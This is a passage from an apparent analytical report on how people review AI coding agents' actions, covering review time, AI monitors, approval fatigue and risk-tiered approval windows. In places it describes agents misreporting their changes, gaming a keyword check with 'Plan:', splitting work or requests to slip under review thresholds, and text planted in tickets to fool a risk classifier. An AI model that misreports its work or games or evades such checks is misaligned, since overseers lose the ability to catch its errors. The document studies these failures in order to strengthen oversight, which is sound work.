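A team can collect reviewing minutes by adding a timer to its review page, as Meta does, but those minutes are not τ. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, reviewers spent longer on AI-labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) pooled earlier experiments on a measure of how tangled code is. The measure correlated with how long people took to understand the code (0.54), but little or not at all with whether they understood it correctly. A predictor trained only on minutes could therefore estimate time accurately without indicating how many errors reviewers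 catch, so the timing sample needs seeded errors.

### Finding the decisions inside a long run

Features of the finished change reveal little about choices the agent made along the way. An agent working for an hour may decide to drop incomplete records or replace a failed method, and the reviewer has to find that decision before she can judge it. AgentMonBench, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests whether an AI monitor can find such decisions for her.

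The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each. In SpecGAP, the researchers delete requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitor has to identify what the program does that the documentation no longer mentions. SilentSwap uses the 500 substitutions that existing tests miss, five to a program. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents, each ending just before the programmer objects to something the agent did. The monitor has to identify the decision that led to the objection.

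Eight models took the test using the original record of each FeedbackTrace session, and they cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. When the researchers arranged the record into a graph that groups related actions and links them to their sources, the best two models reached 61%. Several models ran with reasoning switched off and others with it set low, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do.

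For three of the models, the average share with at least one correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third of runs to 42% in the longest third. Run length therefore helps predict how hard a run is to check, but an AI monitor is also least reliable on the long runs, where a reviewer most needs help.

In the main FeedbackTrace test, the monitor is told that every session contains a decision worth raising. In a separate test, half the sessions contained none. GPT-5.6 Luna, working from the original record, flagged 90% of the sessions that needed a person and 88% of those that did not, so its warnings barely distinguished the two groups. GLM-5.3 with the graph separated them much better, flagging 54% and 16%. If 50 of a team's next 1,000 sessions needed a person, a monitor with GLM-5.3's rates would flag 27 of them, miss 23 and raise 152 false alarms.

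Most failures were errors of judgment. In every FeedbackTrace case the researchers traced, the monitor had access to the relevant events but still chose the wrong decision or explained it incompletely. Some of the people in *Looks Fine to Me* failed in the same way. AgentMonBench shows that finding the decision is hard for a model, but it did not time human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many minutes this adds to τ for a person.

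### Confidence and descriptions from the agent

Asking an agent how sure it is takes little effort but may give a poor estimate of difficulty, because models can be overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, since replaced by newer ones, on 100 programming tasks. After one copy of a model had written a solution, another copy inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but its true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, and its success rate was 22%.

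A team could correct for overconfidence if the estimates ranked good solutions above bad ones, but the three models' estimates did so barely better than chance, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence, but considers such scores useful for ranking, though not as probabilities.

Telling the second copy to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being right, but the fix failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so it didn't help tell them apart.

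Even perfectly calibrated confidence measures only the probability that an action is correct, not τ, the time a person needs to find the error if it's wrong. An agent can be right to doubt a change that a reviewer could check in a minute.

The agent's description of its work is also a risky source of features, because a description that leaves out changes makes the action look easier to check than it is. Gong and colleagues found a clear mismatch between description and code in 406 of 23,247 agent requests, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% to 8.7% across agents, and the automatic detector missed almost half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. Of 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions, 45% claimed changes that the agent had not made and 22% left out significant changes.

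An agent can easily satisfy some features by accident or on purpose. Dao and colleagues' model detects a plan by searching the description for phrases such as "plan:" or "steps:", and they recommend quickly rejecting complex requests that have none. An agent instructed to begin every description with "Plan:" would pass this test without planning anything. Counting files, lines and affected systems from the change itself is safer.

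### Split work and different reviewers

A large task can reach the reviewer as several small ones. Suppose the agent splits its database migration into three pull requests. The first adds the new name columns, the second copies the data across, and the third deletes the old column. Each is short and looks like a five-minute check. But a nightly job still writes to the old column, and a reviewer can find the fault only by considering the copying and the deletion together. More time on each part would not help a reviewer who sees only that part.

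An agent may split its work without intending to deceive, since many projects ask contributors to keep changes small, and small changes are often easier to read. To protect itself, the team can group actions from the same task, set the band from the group as a whole, and have one person review the last part with the earlier ones open. Kudrjavets and colleagues conclude that splitting does not reduce the overall time to review or merge the work.

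The bands are also based on a typical qualified reviewer. If an action has a τ of 20 minutes for one reviewer and 40 for a colleague, a 20-minute review catches 63% of the errors when the first reviewer does it and 39% when the colleague does. If the colleague is only slower, doubling their review time makes up the difference. If they have never worked with the database, they may be unable to recognise some of the errors at all, and the team should give the action to someone else. The team can use results from seeded errors to tell whether a reviewer is slow or unable to recognise some errors, provided that it records who did each review.

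### When the estimate is uncertain

A new type of action has no timing data, and an unusual action may fit none of the types. One safeguard is a minimum review time. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats the common advice to review no more than 200 lines an hour. At that rate, the minimum would be 15 minutes for a 50-line change but only 18 seconds for a one-line change, so each type of action also needs a minimum that doesn't depend on size.

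The other safeguard is to let the reviewer escalate an action to a higher band or a better-placed colleague after she has started. Finding nothing is a poor signal for when to do this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an action contains an error, and the team doesn't know whether its τ is 5 or 80 minutes. She reviews it for ten minutes and finds nothing. The chance of an error is now about 1.5% if τ is 5 minutes and about 9% if it is 80. But she was likely to find nothing in either case (91% and 99%), so she has learned almost nothing about which band is right.

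The team can write down in advance the signs that a reviewer should escalate an action. She should escalate if she cannot state what the correct result would be, has to open a system that the estimate did not include, or cannot run the changed code. The team should log each escalation with its reason. If reviewers escalate a third of the actions of one type, that type is probably in the wrong difficulty band, and the team should time its reviews again.

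## How reviewers tire and come to trust the agent

A team that times its reviewers on seeded errors measures τ under favorable conditions, because the reviewers know there is an error to find. In ordinary work, a reviewer may be on her sixtieth request of the afternoon, when nearly all the others were harmless and the agent has been right for weeks. Each of these conditions can lower her catch rate, because attention declines during long monitoring, people overlook things that seldom appear, and they check a machine less once it has proved reliable. Researchers call the last of these effects *automation complacency*. *Approval fatigue*, the decline in attention after many mostly harmless approval requests, is probably a mixture of all three.

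*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a process because a machine can control it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to watch the machine for mistakes. The computer weighs more variables than she can, and faster, so she cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Keeping a log does not guarantee her attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

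Bainbridge's paper, which argues from other people's studies, makes two testable claims about attention. One is that nobody can watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The other is that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked well for a long time.

### Attention over a long session

The half-hour figure comes from Norman Mackworth, who began studying in 1943 why British radar operators were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). In his best-known experiment, observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. They caught fewer jumps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced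 or removed the decline, while urging people to pay more attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Researchers still disagree about what changes when observers tire. Tired observers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop looking for a while. A tired reviewer might therefore notice an odd command and let it pass, or never read it at all.

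Most of these experiments used signals that vanished within moments, whereas a pull request stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals persist. Breast screening, where readers look for rare cancers in images that also stay on the screen, provides a much larger test.

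Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran a randomised trial covering 1,194,147 women in England, in which two readers examined each woman's images. For half the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order to the first, so that one reader would be fresh for the cases the other saw when tired. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the median batch held only 35 women, which may be too few to tire a reader.

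*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's records to follow 360 readers through as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break. At the median of 36 seconds a case, 200 cases take two hours. Cancer detection did not fall as the readers went on. They sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds a case to 55.1, and called fewer women back for further tests (3.24%, down from 4.66%), mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

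These readers set their own pace and chose their own breaks, so the result shows little about people who have to continue when tired. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss two studies that did find a decline. It was small in a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, where readers detected about 5% fewer cancers by the hundredth case than in the first ten. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, performance declined over time only when the workload was high.

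Someone watching an agent's log scroll past is much like a radar operator, while someone reading a pull request at her own pace is closer to the mammogram readers. Permission prompts fall somewhere between, because the reviewer can take her time over each one but the agent determines how many there are.

### Errors that seldom appear

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security staff also missed a larger share when targets were rare.

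*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 publications, with 62 comparisons between searches in which targets were present about half the time and searches in which they were rarer. When targets were rarer, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. The estimated shift may be too large, because the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

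A leading explanation for why people miss rare targets is that rarity makes them give up sooner. A reviewer who has learned that almost every action is fine may stop after three minutes, no matter how much time she has. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

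All this could make an estimate of τ from seeded errors too low. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors when half the actions contain one, but only 65% in the same review time when errors are rare. On the simplest detection curve, that drop is equivalent to τ more than doubling. But increasing her review time by the same factor might not make up the difference. If she saw the fault and judged it too slight to report, looking longer may not change her mind, and rarity would then have lowered the maximum share of errors she can catch.

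Attempts to slow people down have had mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Detection improved only with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but these also raised false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which forced delays did help.

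Feedback can also make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave feedback after every answer, probably because most of that feedback confirmed there was nothing to find. Praising reviewers for each correct approval may likewise teach them to expect no errors.

The pooled experiments used medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and letters, but no code, so the size of the effect may be quite different for someone checking a database migration. The expectation that nothing is wrong seems likely to carry over, since reviewers can develop it from any queue of mostly harmless actions.

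### Trust in an agent that is usually right

Reviewers can easily miss rare targets even when there is no machine to trust, but complacency depends on what they believe about the system they are checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition of complacency, in which a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than she should and so misses a failure or reacts badly to it. Researchers have seen it in experts as well as novices. In one experiment the paper cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people doing the task by hand.

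Extreme cases of overtrust come from industries with very reliable machines. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes operators who underestimate the chance of error in systems that fail once in ten million hours of use. Coding agents fail far more often than that. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect aids are, perhaps because they expected perfection and then saw a mistake.

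Checking a good agent less can also be sensible. If a team's agent has changed a configuration setting (Action A) correctly 500 times, a quick look at the next change is probably enough. But the reviewer may give the same quick look to the agent's first rewrite of parallel code (Action D), even though those 500 successes are very little evidence that the agent can do this correctly.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

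In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on people approving an agent's actions. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

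The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline accounts for few of the misses. If testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved about 874. They may have approved dangerous commands because they expected harmless prompts, trusted the tool, failed to recognise the danger or saw no reason to protect a test environment. The results do not show which of these explanations apply.

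The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the dangerous command's position.

The testers were not working in their own code, where a destructive command could have erased a week's work, so people protecting their own projects might well do better than 13.6%. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic mode. The article gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

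An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier then in use blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Both articles still recommend that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

According to the August article, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. Anthropic contrasts it with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. The difference could mean that people pay closer attention to larger decisions, but it does not prove this, because a plan gives them more to disagree with and they may reject one only because they prefer another approach.

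The evidence that people want fewer prompts is clearer. About 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and people who choose different modes may be doing different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

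### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

A tired reviewer may recover overnight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that some of the damage from reviewing lasts.

They argue that an agent produces more than its user can read, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As she does less of the work herself, she gets out of practice and loses track of the project, which makes the next review harder. Bainbridge raised the same worry about automated plants. The first operators to supervise them had learned to run plants by hand, but later operators would not have those skills.

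Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the agent's work even harder to review critically.

Researchers have measured only parts of this. The drop from 17% to 5% is evidence of a decline within a session. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on other fields and on developers' accounts of their own experience, including the interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but handing over writing is different from spending months checking an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop only as a possibility.

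Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that these effects are overstated and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a plan with many steps, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This is a reason to doubt that adaptation will solve the problem, but it does not show how large the problem is.

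*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) comes closer to a test. It followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as Mitchell and colleagues would predict. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, which was the large change specific to the repositories with agents. Testing also improved somewhat.

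Awan's result counts against the idea that agents are making reviewers careless, though not decisively. Developers in the comparison group may have used AI tools that left no trace in the repository, which would hide an effect. The study also looked only at how people reviewed and didn't measure how many errors they missed.

Reviewers can get faster without getting worse. The English mammogram readers became 25% faster over a long session and still found as many cancers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a team treat falling review times with a steady approval rate as a sign of waning attention, but a team that sees this pattern should check the catch rate before blaming its reviewers. To test whether overseeing agents does lasting damage, researchers could give the same people comparable seeded errors before and after six months of overseeing them, and do the same with a group that oversees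 none.

### Fewer requests and shorter sessions

Giving a reviewer four hours instead of one does not help if she has stopped reading. If her mind wanders half the time, a 20-minute review includes only ten minutes of attention. She could make up the difference by reviewing for 40 minutes, but that would lengthen the session that tired her.

Sending the reviewer fewer requests is more promising, provided that the ones removed are mostly harmless. If five of 1,000 requests are bad, she sees one bad request in every 200. If a classifier or a fixed permission clears 900 harmless requests, she sees one in every 20 and has a tenth as many to read. Removing 900 at random would leave bad requests just as rare and let most of them through unchecked. Batching requests also helps. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the related changes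 together.

No experiment has established how long a session of reviewing agents should last. Half an hour is a reasonable limit for watching a live log. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that vigilance typically declines within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and sooner in harder tasks, with half the drop in the first 15 minutes. For permission prompts, a team could start with a cap well below 50 prompts per session, since the testers were doing very badly by then. People reviewing pull requests at their own pace can probably decide for themselves when to stop, as the mammogram readers did, as long as nobody penalises them for taking breaks.

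Rotating reviewers gives each one a rest, and Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of a task. But handovers take time. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If reviewers watching an agent swapped every half hour and each needed 15 minutes to catch up first, four hours of watching would take six hours of staff time. Changing reviewers between actions takes less staff time than changing them halfway through a database migration.

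Rest also solves only part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The team can plant errors to check whether a new schedule has helped, but it should tell reviewers that it is doing so. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if someone artificially raised its failure rate to keep them alert.

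## Setting windows by a fixed length or by risk

Even a rested reviewer with a short queue needs to know how long she has to check each action. A team can set this window without estimating τ, either by holding every action for the same time or by holding actions longer when they could do more harm.

### One length for every action

GitHub's wait timer is the simplest fixed window because the job goes ahead when the timer runs out, whether or not anyone has looked at it. To require a decision, a team can add required reviewers. GitHub allows up to six people or teams, requires approval from only one of them, and can stop whoever started a deployment from approving it. A team can also set a minimum review time, for example by disabling the "approve" button for the first five minutes after a reviewer opens the action.

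Fixed windows are predictable. If every change waits 24 hours, a change that the agent submits at noon on Tuesday takes effect at noon on Wednesday, and everyone knows the last moment to object. Fixed windows are also easy to audit, because an auditor needs only two timestamps per action to check whether the team followed its rule. Under a difficulty rule, the auditor would also have to check the estimate of τ. A fixed window doesn't depend on an estimate that someone could get wrong or game, so an agent can't change its window by padding its description with the word "Plan:".

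The drawback is clearest when the fixed length applies to review time. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of the four example actions. On the simplest detection curve, with the bands given earlier, she catches 98% of the errors in configuration changes (Action A), 63% in dependency upgrades and database migrations (B and C), and 22% in parallel rewrites (D). Her last five minutes on the configuration change raise the share of errors caught only from 95% to 98%, whereas five more minutes on the parallel rewrite would raise it from 22% to 27%. Setting the length to suit the hardest action, at 80 minutes each, would increase the total review time for the four from an hour and 20 minutes to more than five hours.

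A long window avoids some of this, because within 24 hours a reviewer can spend five minutes on one action and an hour on another. But it delays the work, and the reviewer still has to work out which action needs the hour. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists uniform oversight as a mistake because it either holds up routine work or lets a serious decision through unchecked. That is a little harsh, because a fixed window does little harm if an agent does one kind of work or nobody minds waiting until morning, and it saves the team from having to estimate anything.

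### Moving time to the answers an AI doubts

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) directly compared equal and unequal review times. The work was done between 2020 and 2022, and the AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs a few facts. Participants judged the model's predictions, which is a much smaller task than reviewing an agent's actions.

In the first experiment, 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They had ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study. They practised on 15 students and saw the right answer after each one. The researchers wanted participants to rely on the AI, so they told them it was 85% accurate. The AI was that accurate on the practice cases, but only 66.5% accurate on the full test data.

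Each person then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen. The students came in four blocks of nine. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block, and could not move on early. The researchers randomized the order of the four lengths for each person. In each block, they also reversed two of the AI's correct predictions. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time at 10 seconds and 67% at 25. They disagreed with the remaining predictions about 10% of the time, whatever the length.

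Every reversed prediction was wrong, so participants who disagreed with one had caught an error, and extra time raised the share of errors they caught. The size of the gain is uncertain because each percentage is based on 94 judgements. The researchers estimated that each extra second added between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points, so 15 extra seconds could add anywhere from about 2 to 27 points. They chose cases that participants knew enough to get right, and errors that an AI makes by itself may be harder to spot.

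Rastogi and colleagues then asked how to divide a limited amount of time. They wrote the accuracy of the person and the AI together as

accuracy = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − a₂),

where p is the chance that the AI is right, a₁ is how often the person agrees with it when it is right, and a₂ is how often she agrees when it is wrong. If more time makes people disagree more, it helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right. The researchers assumed that extra time lowers accuracy on predictions the AI is confident about and raises it on the others. Under that assumption, the best plan is to give confident predictions the shortest time allowed and unsure ones as much as the budget permits.

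The assumption is odd for agent actions. A reviewer who studies a correct database migration for another half hour would probably become surer that it is correct, though she might raise a false alarm.

The second experiment tested the plan on 479 people, who each judged 40 students. The AI was at least 75% confident about half of the students and less confident about the rest. The researchers trained it on only seven of the ten facts so that participants would have information it lacked. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.

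| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time set by AI confidence | 10 if confident, 25 if unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the reason explained | 10 if confident, 25 if unsure | 61.9% | 43.8% |

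The overall differences among the four groups that saw the AI's predictions are small enough to be due to chance, so setting time by confidence did no better overall than giving every student the same time. The explained version clearly helped only when the AI was wrong and unsure. Even then, the extra time may not be the reason, because the "low confidence" label might have helped by itself, and no group saw that label with constant time.

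The largest gap in the last column is between people who saw the AI's prediction and people who didn't. Those who never saw it got 61.8% of these students right, while those who saw it got 37.5% right, or 43.8% with the explanation. How the researchers divided the time doesn't explain this gap, because these groups all had the same 25 seconds.

Participants also seem to have drawn conclusions from the timing. Those whose review times varied without explanation agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the constant-time group. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these people came to distrust the AI because the long slots always went to its least confident predictions. A team that varies its review times should probably tell reviewers why.

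### Why an AI's confidence is not difficulty

The second experiment is weak evidence against a difficulty rule, because it didn't test one. The researchers used the AI's confidence as a stand-in for difficulty, but their own data show it was a poor one. People who worked without the AI, and always had 25 seconds, correctly judged 61.8% of the students the AI got wrong when it was unsure, but only 29.8% of those it got wrong when it was confident. The plan therefore gave people the least time for the AI's confident errors, which were much harder for them to avoid.

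Guessing would have scored 50%, so the facts that misled the AI presumably misled the participants too. Another minute with the same facts might not have helped. On the detection curve, these errors may have a low ceiling as well as a long τ, and a reviewer would need other information to find them.

A rule based on the agent's confidence could give most of the review time to a table name that the agent doubts but somebody can look up in a minute. Confidence still helps estimate how likely an action is to be wrong, if it is better calibrated than the estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected.

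Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that people often assume findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions also hold for actions it takes by itself, but researchers have rarely tested this. The closest later work, *When Should Users Check?*, schedules when a person confirms an agent's progress, but not how long each confirmation lasts. It weighs the time spent confirming every step against the time lost when the user discovers an early mistake only at the end. The schedule depends on how long each part of the cycle takes and how accurate the agent is. In the preliminary study, six of eight participants said that being able to take over at any moment still left them unsure when to look.

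*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) is relevant to short fixed windows. Its results were mixed overall, but people under time pressure relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its advice before forming their own view. Reviewers nearly always see an agent's proposal before forming their own view, because the review starts with the proposal. How much someone relied on the AI in the first half of the study also predicted how much they relied on it in the second. The same short window may therefore suit some reviewers much worse than others.

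### Building risk tiers

AWS recommends three tiers. In the *autonomous* tier, the agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone. In the *notify* tier, medium-risk actions go ahead with an operator's knowledge. In the *approve* tier, high-risk or irreversible actions wait until a person explicitly agrees. AWS wants the team to write these tiers as rules that software enforces when the agent sends a request to another system, because a policy document alone would not stop the agent.

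To build the tiers, a team asks, for each action type on its list, how much harm a wrong action could do and how fully someone could undo it. It might sort the four example actions as follows.

| Action | Likely harm | Can the team undo it? | Tier | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one setting | Low | Yes, within minutes | Autonomous | 5 minutes |
| B: dependency upgrade | Medium | Yes, by restoring the old version | Notify | 20 minutes |
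| C: database migration | High | Only by losing later orders | Approve | 20 minutes |
| D: parallel rewrite of a photo-resizing program | Low | Yes, if the original photos remain | Autonomous | 80 minutes |

These tiers don't specify how long review windows should be. AWS's companion guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, calls for decisions "within a defined time window" but leaves the length to the team. A team might allow a day to reverse a "notify" action and four working hours to decide on an "approve" one. It also has to choose what happens when the time runs out.

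The two pieces of guidance differ on whether low-risk changes need review. Under the first, a low-risk, reversible change can proceed without it. Under the second, only actions that read data can, and even a low-risk change needs one reviewer. The configuration change would therefore need review only under the second, so we can't tell how many of an agent's actions a person will see just from a team saying it follows AWS's tiers.

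The second piece of guidance gives more detail on how to classify an action. The software should combine fixed properties, such as the type of action and the resource it touches, with signals available only at the time of the request, such as how often the agent has made similar requests. Frequency matters because an agent can easily stay under a threshold by making several smaller requests. If refunds above $1,000 need approval, four $300 refunds to one customer would each fall in the lower tier, even though they total $1,200.

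AWS also warns against letting a language model make the final classification if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent. Somebody could plant text in a web page or support ticket that causes the model to mark a dangerous action as low-risk. A model's output can inform the classification, but fixed rules should determine it.

A reviewer can also approve a pattern once and allow later actions that match it without further review. AWS would limit each approval to a particular command, set of parameters or resource, and would either exclude high-risk operations or require someone to reconfirm their approval regularly. Approving a pattern means judging every future action that matches it. Ten seconds may be enough to approve one restart of a test server, but the reviewer should think for longer before approving every future restart.

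An action may belong in a higher tier for reasons besides harm and reversibility. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends human review of any action that is new to the system, affects outsiders or comes with low confidence. It suggests limiting how many reviews each person handles per tier in a given period. Without a limit, the top tier tends to fill up, because nobody wants to be the one who classed a harmful action as safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The second guard's routine referrals use up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous action, even though most people would call that guard safer.

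Mitchell and colleagues criticise guidance from AWS and the software company Salesforce for describing people's roles in oversight but not how they behave after hours of it. The criticism is only partly fair to the AWS guidance on critical decisions, which warns that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamping and tells teams to look for signs of fatigue, but sets no limit on how many approvals one person should face.

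### Who decides what counts as risky

People have to draw the lines between tiers, and they often disagree, even though the tiers look objective once software enforces them. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by hand. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, a fair number of actions would change tier if a different colleague sorted them. A team can reduce this inconsistency by having several people classify each *type* of action and discuss the cases where they differ, which is much less work than debating every request.

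People may also be worse at writing rules in advance than at judging actions one at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) put participants through a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Some participants approved or refused actions as they arose, while others first set up four rules about what the agent could do. In the initial sample of 94 people, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. The main analysis, which added more rule-writers, gave a similar result.

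The participants were individuals with four rules each, and a company can do better by testing its tiers against past actions before relying on them. But someone still sets each tier before seeing the action, and this experiment suggests that deciding in advance lets through actions that the same sort of person would have refused after seeing them.

### Where the pause belongs

The length of a review window hardly matters if it opens too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways people's interactions with agents go wrong, includes failures that somebody noticed but had no real chance to stop. The time left before the action takes effect determines whether the user can prevent the harm or only respond to it.

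*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent is useful because its user can stop watching, but the checking she used to do is still needed. It moves into the software around the agent, which grants permissions, keeps records and determines when to pause. If that software records everything but never pauses, the user can see exactly what went wrong, but only after it is too late to intervene.

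They would have the agent pause just before a change that is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects someone other than the user. They do not conclude that people should approve more steps, since constant requests lead to habitual clicking. An agent filling in forms on a website should ask before the final "submit", not at every click. An agent booking flights should show the user the exact itinerary, price and restrictions before it pays, because a vague "shall I proceed?" gives the user little to check.

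When an agent writes code, a team can easily put the pause in the wrong place. Reviewing a pull request before the merge works if merging is the consequential step. But if the agent's tests have already called an outside service, or one of its commands has exposed a password, part of the action has happened before the review starts.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers, to see how often published work deals with this. Thirty clearly distinguished actions by their stakes, uncertainty or something similar, but only six clearly described a pause before a consequential action. Another 40 mentioned something like human review without making its timing or scope clear. The sample was hand-picked, one person did the main coding, and a system may have controls that its documents leave out. The audit is therefore evidence of what developers publish,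 but weak evidence of how many agents lack a well-placed pause.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus also uses risk and reversibility to determine where humans make decisions. It adds a principle of graduated autonomy, under which a team relaxes approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. It cites Singapore's own governance framework, which lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. Difficulty of checking is not one of the four, although the Consensus itself mentions complexity.

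Graduated autonomy is reasonable, but it depends on how well reviewers catch the agent's errors. If they catch one error in five, an agent that makes five errors in every 100 actions will appear to make one. A team that relies on that record may relax approval only because reviewers missed most of the errors.

### What the EU's Article 14 requires

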